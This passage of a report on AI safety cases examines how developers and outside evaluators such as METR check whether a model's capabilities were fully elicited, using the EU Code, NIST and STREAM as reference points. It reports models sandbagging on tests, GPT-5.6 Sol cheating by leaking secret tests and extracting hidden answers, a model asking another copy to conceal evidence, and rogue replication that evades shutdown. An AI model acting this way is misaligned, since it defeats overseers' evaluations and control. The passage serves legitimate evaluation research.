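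Goemans and colleagues also considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case about misuse. That seems doubtful if models can recognise tests, because a model that holds back only when it recognises a test would use its full capabilities for an attacker, whose requests don't look like a test.

### A declared assumption or partial evidence?

Some of this supports leaving C8.2 as a declared assumption until detection improves. METR (2026), writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, warns that it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It believes traditional tests before release cannot settle whether they have, since the answer requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Weak evidence can also mislead, as in the auditing game, where the blue team recommended a sandbagging model for release after 160 hours of work.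 A reviewer who had read only "we assume that the model did not sandbag" would have been better informed, or at least less misled, than one who had read that recommendation.

OpenAI takes the other side in its playbook. It accepts that the signs of awareness complicate Apollo's result, but argues that readers are better off knowing both. Apollo's record supports this view. A test that can't prove a model is honest may still detect sandbagging, as Apollo's tests did with earlier models, and a developer who had assumed good behaviour would have missed it.

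The case for partial evidence is stronger, provided the developer doesn't present it as proof that the model was honest. In the 40-task example, the developer could support the claim "after training on solved tasks of every kind in the test, the model solved 9" and declare the assumption "the model did not resist this training". The reviewer can check the claim against the records. The assumption is much narrower than "there was no sandbagging", and a reviewer who knows the work on built models can judge how plausible it is.

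The earlier calculation assumed that one in ten dangerous models sandbags, and even perfect effort left a 9% probability of danger. If training on solved tasks would bring out the hidden ability in four in five of those sandbaggers, that probability drops to about 2%. But the four-in-five figure is invented, and the only experiments that could suggest a real one used models that people had built to sandbag. A developer who relies on such a figure should list it in the safety case as an assumption.

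## How have outside evaluators handled what they could not check?

METR had to make this choice in its evaluations of OpenAI's models, because it needed some information that only OpenAI's staff had. METR's main measurement is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If the time horizon is short enough, METR concludes that the model is too weak to cause certain kinds of disaster. This inability argument depends on adequate elicitation.

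METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR takes no payment for this work, but developers give it access and free use of their models.

### GPT-5 and the first checklist

In August 2025, METR judged that GPT-5 and slightly more advanced models were unlikely to pose a threat by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or through "rogue replication", in which an AI system gets hold of money and computers, keeps itself running and evades shutdown. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

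METR ran the tests itself and used an AI monitor to read GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, which made it more confident in the low score. The monitor also found many cases of cheating, which made METR less confident in some of the successes.

METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about matters METR could not test from outside. METR reported that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But Lucas Sato of METR confirmed on the forum LessWrong that the public report omits the checklist's exact wording and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

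METR had OpenAI's assertion, which is more than an unstated assumption but less than an independently checked claim. The public had even less. Readers knew that OpenAI's answers had reassured METR but not what METR had asked, so they could not tell whether the answers were precise or evasive.

### The published table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Three months later, METR published a summary of the answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks. METR paired each of its key assumptions with what OpenAI had asserted. The table below paraphrases those pairs and adds what METR could check and where each pair belongs on the scale.

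| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assertion | METR's own check | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead the evaluation | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | A small sample of the model's reasoning | Assertion with a little evidence |
| The model is not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | Its abilities fit the trend in training compute, and its reasoning should be no harder to monitor than METR would assume | Scores that were on trend | Assertion |
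| METR's results fit what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knows of nothing that directly contradicts them and has shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | Other scaffolds and a large token budget | Evidence for what METR tried, assertion for the rest |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety work, and humans have some oversight of its security-critical work | None reported | Assertion |
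| METR's six-month forecast uses reasonable assumptions | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | The confidential information | Evidence for METR, assertion for everyone else |

None of the five reaches the top of the scale. METR states that it did not independently verify OpenAI's statements and assumed they were true for the assessment. The statements are therefore assumptions in the sense of the 2011 ISO standard, and each has a reason attached.

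The third pair is the closest to elicitation adequacy, and METR did much of the testing itself. It gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. An earlier limit was 2 million, which Sato acknowledged might be out of date. METR also tried two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex. The estimated time horizon was under an hour with Codex, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were not identical. OpenAI now asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, but an evaluator who ran only that baseline would probably have underestimated this model badly.

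METR then checked its own test for faults by reading many failed runs of an earlier version of the model, and found 7 tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Without them, the time horizon rose to 3 hours and 28 minutes. If METR also counted successful cheating as legitimate, it rose to about 5 hours and 15 minutes. None of these checks changed METR's view, because even a time horizon of 20 hours would be below what it considered necessary for the two threats.

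This margin also makes OpenAI's wording easier to accept. The company had to share only techniques "known to drastically improve performance", so it could have withheld a scaffold that improved performance by 50%. That hardly matters for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because a better scaffold would have to multiply its time horizon by more than seven to reach 20 hours. The same wording would be too loose for a model that solved 12 of the 40 tasks, because a one-third improvement would take it to the threshold.

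### Evidence that depends on assertions

METR's evidence on sandbagging was more limited. It examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. Only 31 of them came from the kind of task METR uses to measure the time horizon, and 11 of those 31 came from an early version of the model. The other 50 came from scenarios that test for misbehaviour such as blackmail, or for the ability to plan sabotage.

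An AI monitor screened the 31 transcripts. In an earlier test, it had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If the model had openly considered sandbagging in 5% of its runs, and the monitor caught this at the same 79% rate, there would still be a 29% chance that it caught none in 31 transcripts. METR called its evidence weak and said it was not as confident as it would like to be.

Even this evidence depends on the first assertion in the table, because METR can read the transcripts but can't see how OpenAI trained the model. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, clean transcripts would be very weak evidence.

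The second pair has a similar problem. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's score was on trend, but a model that was far ahead of the trend and held back could get the same score. OpenAI's statement that the result fits the amount of training compute counts against this, but METR had to take that statement on trust. METR's summary of the second statement also refers to the reasoning of "GPT-5" instead of the new model. This may be left over from the August checklist, but the published version does not explain it.

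The fifth assertion is the hardest for the public to assess, because METR's summary gives only its topic. METR wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI might develop in the following six months. It assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models internally 60 days before release, and calculated a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. After OpenAI gave it confidential information, METR settled on a more cautious limit of 20 hours. Readers can't see that information, but they can compare the forecast with later results. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public tracker in April 2026. Its estimate for that model fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the runs. Both figures are below the 20-hour limit, although the limit was meant to cover unreleased models too.

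The timetable shows how much an outsider depends on the developer. METR got access to an early version on 4 November 2025 and sent the checklist the next day. OpenAI answered the most critical parts on 10 November. On 12 November, it told METR that a bug might have affected the version under test and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR shared a draft of its report two days later.

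This is similar to the faulty server in the discussion of the cyber template. OpenAI reported the problem, which counts in its favour. If it had missed the bug or not reported it, METR might have unknowingly published results from a faulty version.

### When elicitation brings out cheating

By June 2026, METR was getting better access but had more trouble interpreting the results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual safety restrictions, access to the raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR developed for its Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes that project as an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

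GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard method, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
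- If METR discards the runs with cheating, it is about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. This leaves no data at all for several of the long tasks that matter most.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the second and third figures would be unreliable in any case.

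The effect of cheating has grown from model to model:

| Model | No credit for cheating | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | About 2.75 hours | About 3.8 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | About 6 hours | About 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours |

Three models are too few to establish a trend, and METR changed its set of tasks after the first model. But the table shows why a higher score does not always mean better elicitation. METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats. Evaluators who try ten scaffolds and keep the one with the highest score may therefore pick the one that encourages the most cheating, which would raise the score without showing whether the model can do the tasks.

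Counting every cheat as a failure is also risky in an inability argument. Suppose the model in the 40-task test solves 6 tasks honestly and cheats on 12. It scores 6 if cheating counts as failure and 18 if cheating counts as success, which is above the threshold of 16. If the evaluators discard the 12 tasks, the score is 6 of 28, or about 9 of 40. But the model may have cheated because that was quicker, and it might have been able to solve all 12 honestly. The evaluators should close the loopholes and run those tasks again. On a hacking test, they also have to decide whether breaking into the scoring software is evidence of the ability they are testing for.

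METR had no robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This may well be right, but it depends more on OpenAI's word than the conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did. The margin has also shrunk. METR did not apply the 20-hour limit to GPT-5.6 Sol, but even under its standard method the confidence interval extends to twice that limit.

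### What an outsider can support

An outside evaluator's level of access largely determines how much they have to take on trust. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word, and fine-tune the model on their own data. With white-box access, they can see all of the model's internal workings.

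Black-box access can be better than it sounds. Charnock and colleagues include versions without refusals and the raw reasoning in this level, so everything METR listed for GPT-5.6 Sol falls under it. Each missing kind of access takes away a different subclaim. In the 40-task test, the effects would be roughly these:

| What the outsider lacks | What the outsider can still support | What remains an assumption |
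|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | "No prompt or scaffold we tried gets the model to 16 tasks." | "Fine-tuning would not get it there either." |
| A version without refusals | "The product solves 6 tasks with its safeguards on." | "The model could not solve the tasks it refused." |
| Reasoning traces | "The model solved 6 tasks, and its tools worked." | "Nothing in its reasoning suggests that it held back." |

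Outside evaluators who can't fine-tune a model have less evidence against both ordinary under-elicitation and sandbagging. Without access to a version that doesn't refuse, they can support a claim about the product but not an inability argument. Reasoning traces help distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real limit in capability, but they can't prove that the model performed as well as it could.

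Charnock and colleagues also grade the information developers give evaluators. They class assertions about internal test runs, including yes/no answers, as "minimal", and cite a statement METR received from OpenAI as an example. "Substantial" information includes the methods and confidence intervals behind the developer's results. "Comprehensive" information includes the full internal reports, the transcripts and the design of the developer's scaffold. The scaffold design would be especially useful for judging elicitation, but developers are least likely to share information in this category.

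One kind of access can't simply replace another. If a developer doesn't allow fine-tuning, answering more questions won't show evaluators what fine-tuning would have revealed. Evaluators also need time to use their access. The European Union's code of practice considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, but METR shared its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten calendar days after first getting access.

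Developers have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. Someone who fine-tunes a model to be dangerous learns things that would help an attacker if leaked, and next-word probabilities can reveal details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage these risks and offer grey-box access now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. But they relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

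Outside evaluators who can't fine-tune a model can review how the developer fine-tuned it. METR did this for OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, and in October 2025 it published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Such a review can support the claim that the training was well designed, but the reviewer still has to trust the reported scores.

### Is a developer's word evidence?

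A developer's assertion is evidence if the developer is less likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. Adapting Kaur's formula for failed searches shows how much this matters. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer has a much better scaffold than the one the evaluators used, and the developer states that it has none. If that is true, the developer would say so 95% of the time. If it is false, the developer might still say so half the time, perhaps because the person answering has never heard of the scaffold. The statement then lowers the probability of a better scaffold from 50% to about 34%. If the developer would make the false statement only 10% of the time, the probability drops to about 10%. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the same statement can be weak or strong evidence, depending on the consequences of getting it wrong.

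METR attributes the OpenAI statements to the company as a whole, so outside readers can't tell whether the person who answered had asked the teams that build scaffolds. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that no accountability mechanism shows whether companies run their evaluations well, and that outside evaluations sometimes suggest stronger capabilities than the companies' own do.

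A named signatory would help, mainly because people are more likely to check a statement if they have to sign it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing outside evaluators' findings and overseeing the response. The paper doesn't propose that this employee vouch for the developer's own statements, but the same person could sign the answers to a checklist and record whom they asked.

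Penalties for false statements would discourage lying, but they do less about honest ignorance, and they encourage lawyers to narrow the wording. "We know of no evidence that directly contradicts the results" is already hard to prove false. A penalty would be more effective for a statement such as "on 10 November, no scaffold in our internal records solved more than 8 of the 40 tasks", because somebody could check the records.

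An audit would check what outside evaluators could not, provided it covered the right question. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires the largest developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. But an auditor could find that a company had followed its published procedures without asking whether it had told METR about its best scaffold.

Until someone checks a company's claims, its willingness to disclose bad news may be the best sign of its credibility. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents. A company that admits embarrassing facts is more believable when it says there are no others, although it could also disclose minor problems to hide a serious one.

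In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR has come closer to checking a developer's assertions. Anthropic gave METR (2025) unredacted drafts of a report on whether Claude models might sabotage work. For the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal team's review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. These documents and answers still came from the developer, but a reviewer who can ask follow-up questions can notice when two answers are inconsistent, which is harder with a checklist that OpenAI fills in once.

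The evaluator also has to be free to report that a developer's answer was false. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers should not mistake the arrangement for robust formal oversight.

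Charnock and colleagues propose stronger terms in their paper on embedded assessments. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with the same access as employees who do similar work. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. It could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

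In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. Even on site, the evaluators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators.

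Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment. With the first two, an evaluator could properly check the fourth assertion in METR's table, about opportunities for sabotage. Capability elicitation is not on the list, but an evaluator with an employee's access could also check the third assertion by asking the engineers which scaffold they use for their own work and running the test with it.

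## What must developers disclose about elicitation, and what do they disclose?

Most readers of a safety case can't ask the developer's engineers which scaffold they use. They have only what the developer wrote down, so what they can learn about elicitation depends heavily on what rules and standards require developers to disclose.

### The European Union's Code

The most detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models that could cause large-scale harm. The EU's AI Act binds the companies that make such models, but signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool for complying with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may also show compliance in other ways. The Commission's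 powers to enforce the rules, for instance by requesting information or recalling a model, were due to start on 2 August 2026.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code deals with elicitation. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The techniques it mentions include fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolds, tools and more computing power while the model works. There are two minimum conditions:

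- The evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario.
- They must also match the way people are expected to use the model, for instance by giving it equivalent tools.

The first condition ties adequacy to the attacker, as Goemans and colleagues do. The second can require more. Suppose the developer of the 40-task test sells its model as part of a coding agent with an excellent scaffold. A novice couldn't build that scaffold but gets it with the subscription, so the evaluators have to use it too.

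The Code's glossary defines best practice as the methods that AI providers accept as the best at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront that goes beyond this. A developer that elicits as well as its competitors may therefore still fall short of the state-of-the-art standard. But regulators can't easily tell where the forefront is if developers keep their best scaffolds secret.

Appendix 3.1 requires three further qualities of every evaluation, and the glossary gives examples of how to demonstrate each one:

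- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate for the test setting. Evaluators can repeat the test with stronger and weaker prompts, and read the runs closely.
- **External validity** means that the result can stand in for the model's behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators can document how the test environment differs from the real world.
- **Reproducibility** means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can securely give the EU's AI Office its code and elicitation techniques, or have an outside team reproduce the result.

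These are only examples, so a signatory can demonstrate the same quality in another way. The Code is more specific about resources. Test teams must have enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. This requirement would cover the broken tool and the refused tasks in the 40-task example.

### A statement or evidence?

The Code requires both, but mainly for the regulator. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each model and publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The two differ a good deal:

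| | Full report to the AI Office | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| How the evaluators elicited the model | A description | Nothing specific |
| Results | All results that help to understand the risks | A high-level description of the risk assessment |
| Individual runs | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request | Nothing specific |
| The test team's access and resources | A description | Nothing specific |

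The description of the elicitation could be little more than an assertion, but the samples are evidence, though five may be too few. Suppose a broken tool spoiled 10 of the 40 runs, which could lower a score from 16 to 6. Five randomly chosen runs would include none of the spoiled ones about 22% of the time. With ten runs, that chance falls below 4%, which is why the AI Office's right to ask for more matters. However many samples the developer provides, they can't show how the model would have scored with a scaffold that nobody tried.

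The full report must also justify why the risks are acceptable, detail the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions are close to a list of defeaters. For example, the 40-task developer could list "a public scaffold gets this model to 16 tasks" as one of them. On request, signatories must also justify their choice of a method they rely on as state of the art. A signatory that does all this comes close to treating elicitation adequacy as a supported subclaim, although the Code doesn't describe it in the language of assurance cases.

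One exception could let under-elicitation go undetected. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators or a published summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. A weak elicitation setup makes that condition easier to meet. The European Commission's text requires a safety margin for measurement errors, and it rules out the exception if there are other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown. But a company that has under-elicited its new model may not be aware of such grounds.

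### NIST's draft

AI 800-2, a guide to automated tests from the American standards institute NIST, is voluntary and still a draft. NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited that draft in July. NIST asked commenters which of the draft's practices were existing best practices and which were only emerging, so a developer who follows it can't yet claim to have met a settled standard.

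The draft covers how to choose tests, run them, analyse the results and report them. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the draft calls capability elicitation "performance optimisation". Drawing on the draft, the Network lists three aims for test design: comparability between models, similarity to real use, and control of costs.

The first and third aims can conflict with elicitation. Suppose the 40-task developer uses the same prompt for the new model as for last year's. The comparison may be fair, but if the prompt suits only the old model, the new one's score doesn't show what it could do. The Network accepts that evaluators may need different prompts for different models to find out what each can do. It considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A developer who cites AI 800-2 should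 therefore state whether its test was meant to compare models or to find the most that one model can do.

### STREAM and the reports it graded

Many developers publish a report on a model's safety tests, known as a system card or model card, when they release the model. STREAM is a voluntary checklist for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) grades reports against the first version of STREAM, which has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin also led the work on STREAM, so the grading is not fully independent.

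Three of the criteria are about elicitation. A report should name the exact model version, state which safeguards were active during the test and how the evaluators adapted to them, and describe the elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail". Two other criteria would help a reviewer just as much. The report should give results under alternative conditions, which would show how much a better prompt or scaffold added. It should also state what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer decided this in advance.

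Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually graded each test independently. The three authors then settled disagreements and sent their grades to the companies for comment. A report could satisfy a criterion fully, partially or not at all.

None of the three reports gave full details of the elicitation procedure or stated concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions. Apparently, none gave even the minimum detail on elicitation that STREAM asks for. Of STREAM's 23 criteria (counting alternatives for different kinds of test once), 16 were at least partially satisfied by one or more reports. The remaining seven match the number listed as met by no report, and elicitation detail is on that list.

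The reports did better on other criteria, though unevenly. The o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a score if a report doesn't explain its test conditions. OpenAI's o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct option per question, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to select every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may have been unable to distinguish the two models. OpenAI stated in its o3 report which format it had used but didn't explain how that choice might affect the result, though SecureBio published its recommendation on format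 only after the report came out. This example concerns test format rather than elicitation, but a reader who doesn't know the token limit or the scaffold is even less able to interpret a score.

The comparison covers only three reports, all published before STREAM. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that disclosed more than most, so the rest of the industry was probably worse.

### Eight developers side by side

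A wider comparison from later that year supports this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation with Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their techniques. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned".

These five companies may still have done elicitation and complied with the Code, which requires the description only from signatories and only in the report to the AI Office. But to treat a low score in their reports as evidence of low capability, a reader would have to assume that the elicitation was adequate. Three of the five models (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6) have public weights that others can fine-tune, so readers have the most reason to ask whether the developers of these models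 tried fine-tuning them first.

The reports on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 were among the more detailed:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Several attempts per task | Up to 5 on long virology tasks | Up to 12 on hacking challenges |
| Scaffold | Resets and automatic summaries in a hacking test | Used "where relevant", without naming the tests |
| Prompts | Improved after studying failures, in tests on weapons such as biological ones | Same as for the scaffold |
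| Version trained not to refuse | Used in the tests on such weapons | Same as for the scaffold |

The Anthropic report is easier to examine because it links each technique to a kind of test. Readers of the GPT-5 report often can't tell whether a low score came from a test that used the better scaffold or the version without refusals. Still, almost everything in the table is evidence of effort. Readers can see that Anthropic improved its prompts, but not whether the last improvement added ten points or none.

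Outsiders can check only some of what developers disclose. They can rerun a public hacking test with 12 attempts per challenge and see whether the score is similar, but they can't rerun the tests that used a version without refusals, because the public doesn't get that version. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro usefully includes the number and length of runs in its tests of AI research skills, where the model had either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, so a reader can compare many short attempts with a few long ones for nearly the same total time.

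### What developers promise in advance

System cards report on tests after the fact. Companies also publish safety frameworks, in which they say in advance how they will test their models and what they will do about the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The graders scored each framework on each criterion and gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

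Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%. These totals are a poor measure of elicitation, since they also cover matters such as whether a company has a chief risk officer. The 75% that one developer got for promising to match the resources of relevant attackers is far above any company's overall score.

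The graders assessed whether a company had made a promise, and they acknowledge that this may not reflect what the company does. A team may elicit well without having promised to. But promises have started to matter legally. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The risk of a fine gives a company a reason to prefer "we will elicit as appropriate" to "we will fine-tune every model on at least 300 solved tasks", because the specific promise is easier to break. The graders found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" throughout the frameworks.

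### Academic papers leave it out too

Independent research may not help a reviewer who distrusts a developer's report, because academic papers often test weaker models and leave out the settings. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found this in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They searched a large database of publications, found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that evaluated language models.

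For 12,668 of these, they could measure how far the tested model was behind the best public model at the time of the test. They used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap is growing by about 4 points a year.

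The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when they ran their tests, so the auditors had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that did state the date and had a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may exaggerate the gap, or researchers who record dates may also take more care to test recent models. Either way, the typical paper tested a weaker model than was available.

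The figures on reporting bear more directly on elicitation:

- Only 18.4% of the full papers stated the date of the test.
- Of the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether this feature was on. In abstracts, the share was 2.2%.
- About 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

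A paper may thus report that "AI fails at" some task when a small model failed at it with its reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such choices compound. If a test falls 5% short in each of nine independent respects, it captures only 63% of what the model can do (0.95⁹), and at 10% each it captures 39%. In reality the respects aren't independent, and extra computing time can partly make up for a weak scaffold. They stress that they didn't rerun any tests, so they can't say how many of the reported failures a better model or setup would reverse.

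Their remedy is a 13-item reporting checklist, backed by journals and funders. In a safety case, a developer shouldn't use "published studies find that models can't do this" to support elicitation adequacy without checking what those studies ran.

### Reasons for keeping details secret

Developers have reasons to withhold some details of their elicitation. The European Commission's Code lets signatories remove details from the published summary if publishing them would undermine safety or security measures, or reveal sensitive commercial information. Both reasons can apply to elicitation, because a scaffold that makes a model better at hacking is useful to criminals and one that makes it better at programming is useful to competitors. Reed and colleagues mention a third concern, that future models may train on published test questions. They think publishing a single example question, redacted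 if necessary, would avoid most of the problem.

These reasons don't explain most of the gaps. An attacker would probably gain little from learning that each run could use 50 million tokens, or that the score stopped rising at 8 million. The academic papers suggest that habit plays a large part. Nearly four in five papers on reasoning models didn't say whether the model's reasoning was on, though this is seldom worth keeping secret.

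Developers can show sensitive details to a reviewer in confidence. The EU Code requires signatories to give the AI Office the full report without redactions, unless national security law demands them. Outside evaluators must agree to protect confidential information before they get access to it. For public reports, STREAM similarly allows a third party's confirmation to count in place of missing details if the developer explains that it left them out because they were sensitive.

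Such a confirmation is more useful when it includes specific results. The 40-task developer could publish the token limit, the number of attempts and the curve, and let an outside reviewer see the scaffold's code and the fine-tuning data. It could then report that the reviewer ran its scaffold against the best public one on the 20 development tasks, and that its own solved two more. This would give other readers a result they can weigh without revealing the code, whereas stating only that an independent expert had reviewed the elicitation would add little.

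Confidential review also has to happen early enough. The EU Code requires a company to give the AI Office the full report only by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify accepting the risks but doesn't have to describe how the evaluators elicited the model. The regulator may therefore first read about the elicitation three weeks after the model's release.

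## What does each choice hide from a reviewer, and what does it expose?

However early a reviewer sees the details of the elicitation, what they can do with them depends on how the developer has written the safety case. The developer of the 40-task test could treat adequacy as an assumption. This draft and the next are invented, like the test:

> **Claim:** The model cannot raise a novice to the level of a trained attacker.
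>
> **Evidence:** The model solved 6 of 40 tasks. We decided in advance that 16 would indicate danger.
>
> **Assumption:** Our evaluators elicited the model's capabilities adequately.

Or the developer could keep the claim and the evidence, and replace the assumption with a subclaim:

> **Subclaim:** No prompt, scaffold or training within a novice's reach gets the model to 16 tasks.
>
> **Evidence:** We tried five scaffolds, and the last three solved no task that the first two had missed. The score stopped rising at 8 million tokens, although runs could use 50 million and no other limit ended them. Training on 300 solved tasks raised the score to 9.
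>
> **Defeater 1:** A broken tool may have spoiled some runs. *Resolved: two people read all 34 failed runs, fixed one fault and repeated the runs it had affected.*
>
> **Defeater 2:** A novice may find a public scaffold that we missed. *Resolved: we searched the leaderboards up to the day of the test and tried the three best scaffolds.*
>
> **Defeater 3:** The model may have held back and resisted the training. *Residual doubt: we cannot rule this out.*

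Both drafts rely on the same test, and poor elicitation would undermine both conclusions. They differ in what a reviewer can do about it:

| | Adequacy as an assumption | Adequacy as a subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| What can a reviewer challenge? | Whether the assumption is plausible | Each piece of evidence, each answer to a defeater, and the lack of a fourth defeater |
| Who must answer? | The reviewer has to find a reason for doubt, and whoever approves the release takes the risk | The developer |
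| What finding would overturn it? | Someone gets the model to 16 tasks, and the developer agrees that their method counts | Someone gets the model to 16 tasks with anything within a novice's reach |

A reviewer who suspects that the command line was broken can only ask the developer about it if they have the assumption draft, but with the subclaim draft they can ask for the 34 failed runs and read them. If they find a fault that the two readers missed, the developer has to repeat the affected runs, even if nobody has yet got the model to complete 16 tasks.

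The subclaim draft also contains a number that the assumption draft leaves out. Training raised the score to 9, which is still well below 16 but half as high again as the 6 that the assumption draft reports. A developer could know about the 9 and still write the assumption draft without a false word in it. (The 2011 ISO standard would have required them to attach the result.)

### The case for an assumption

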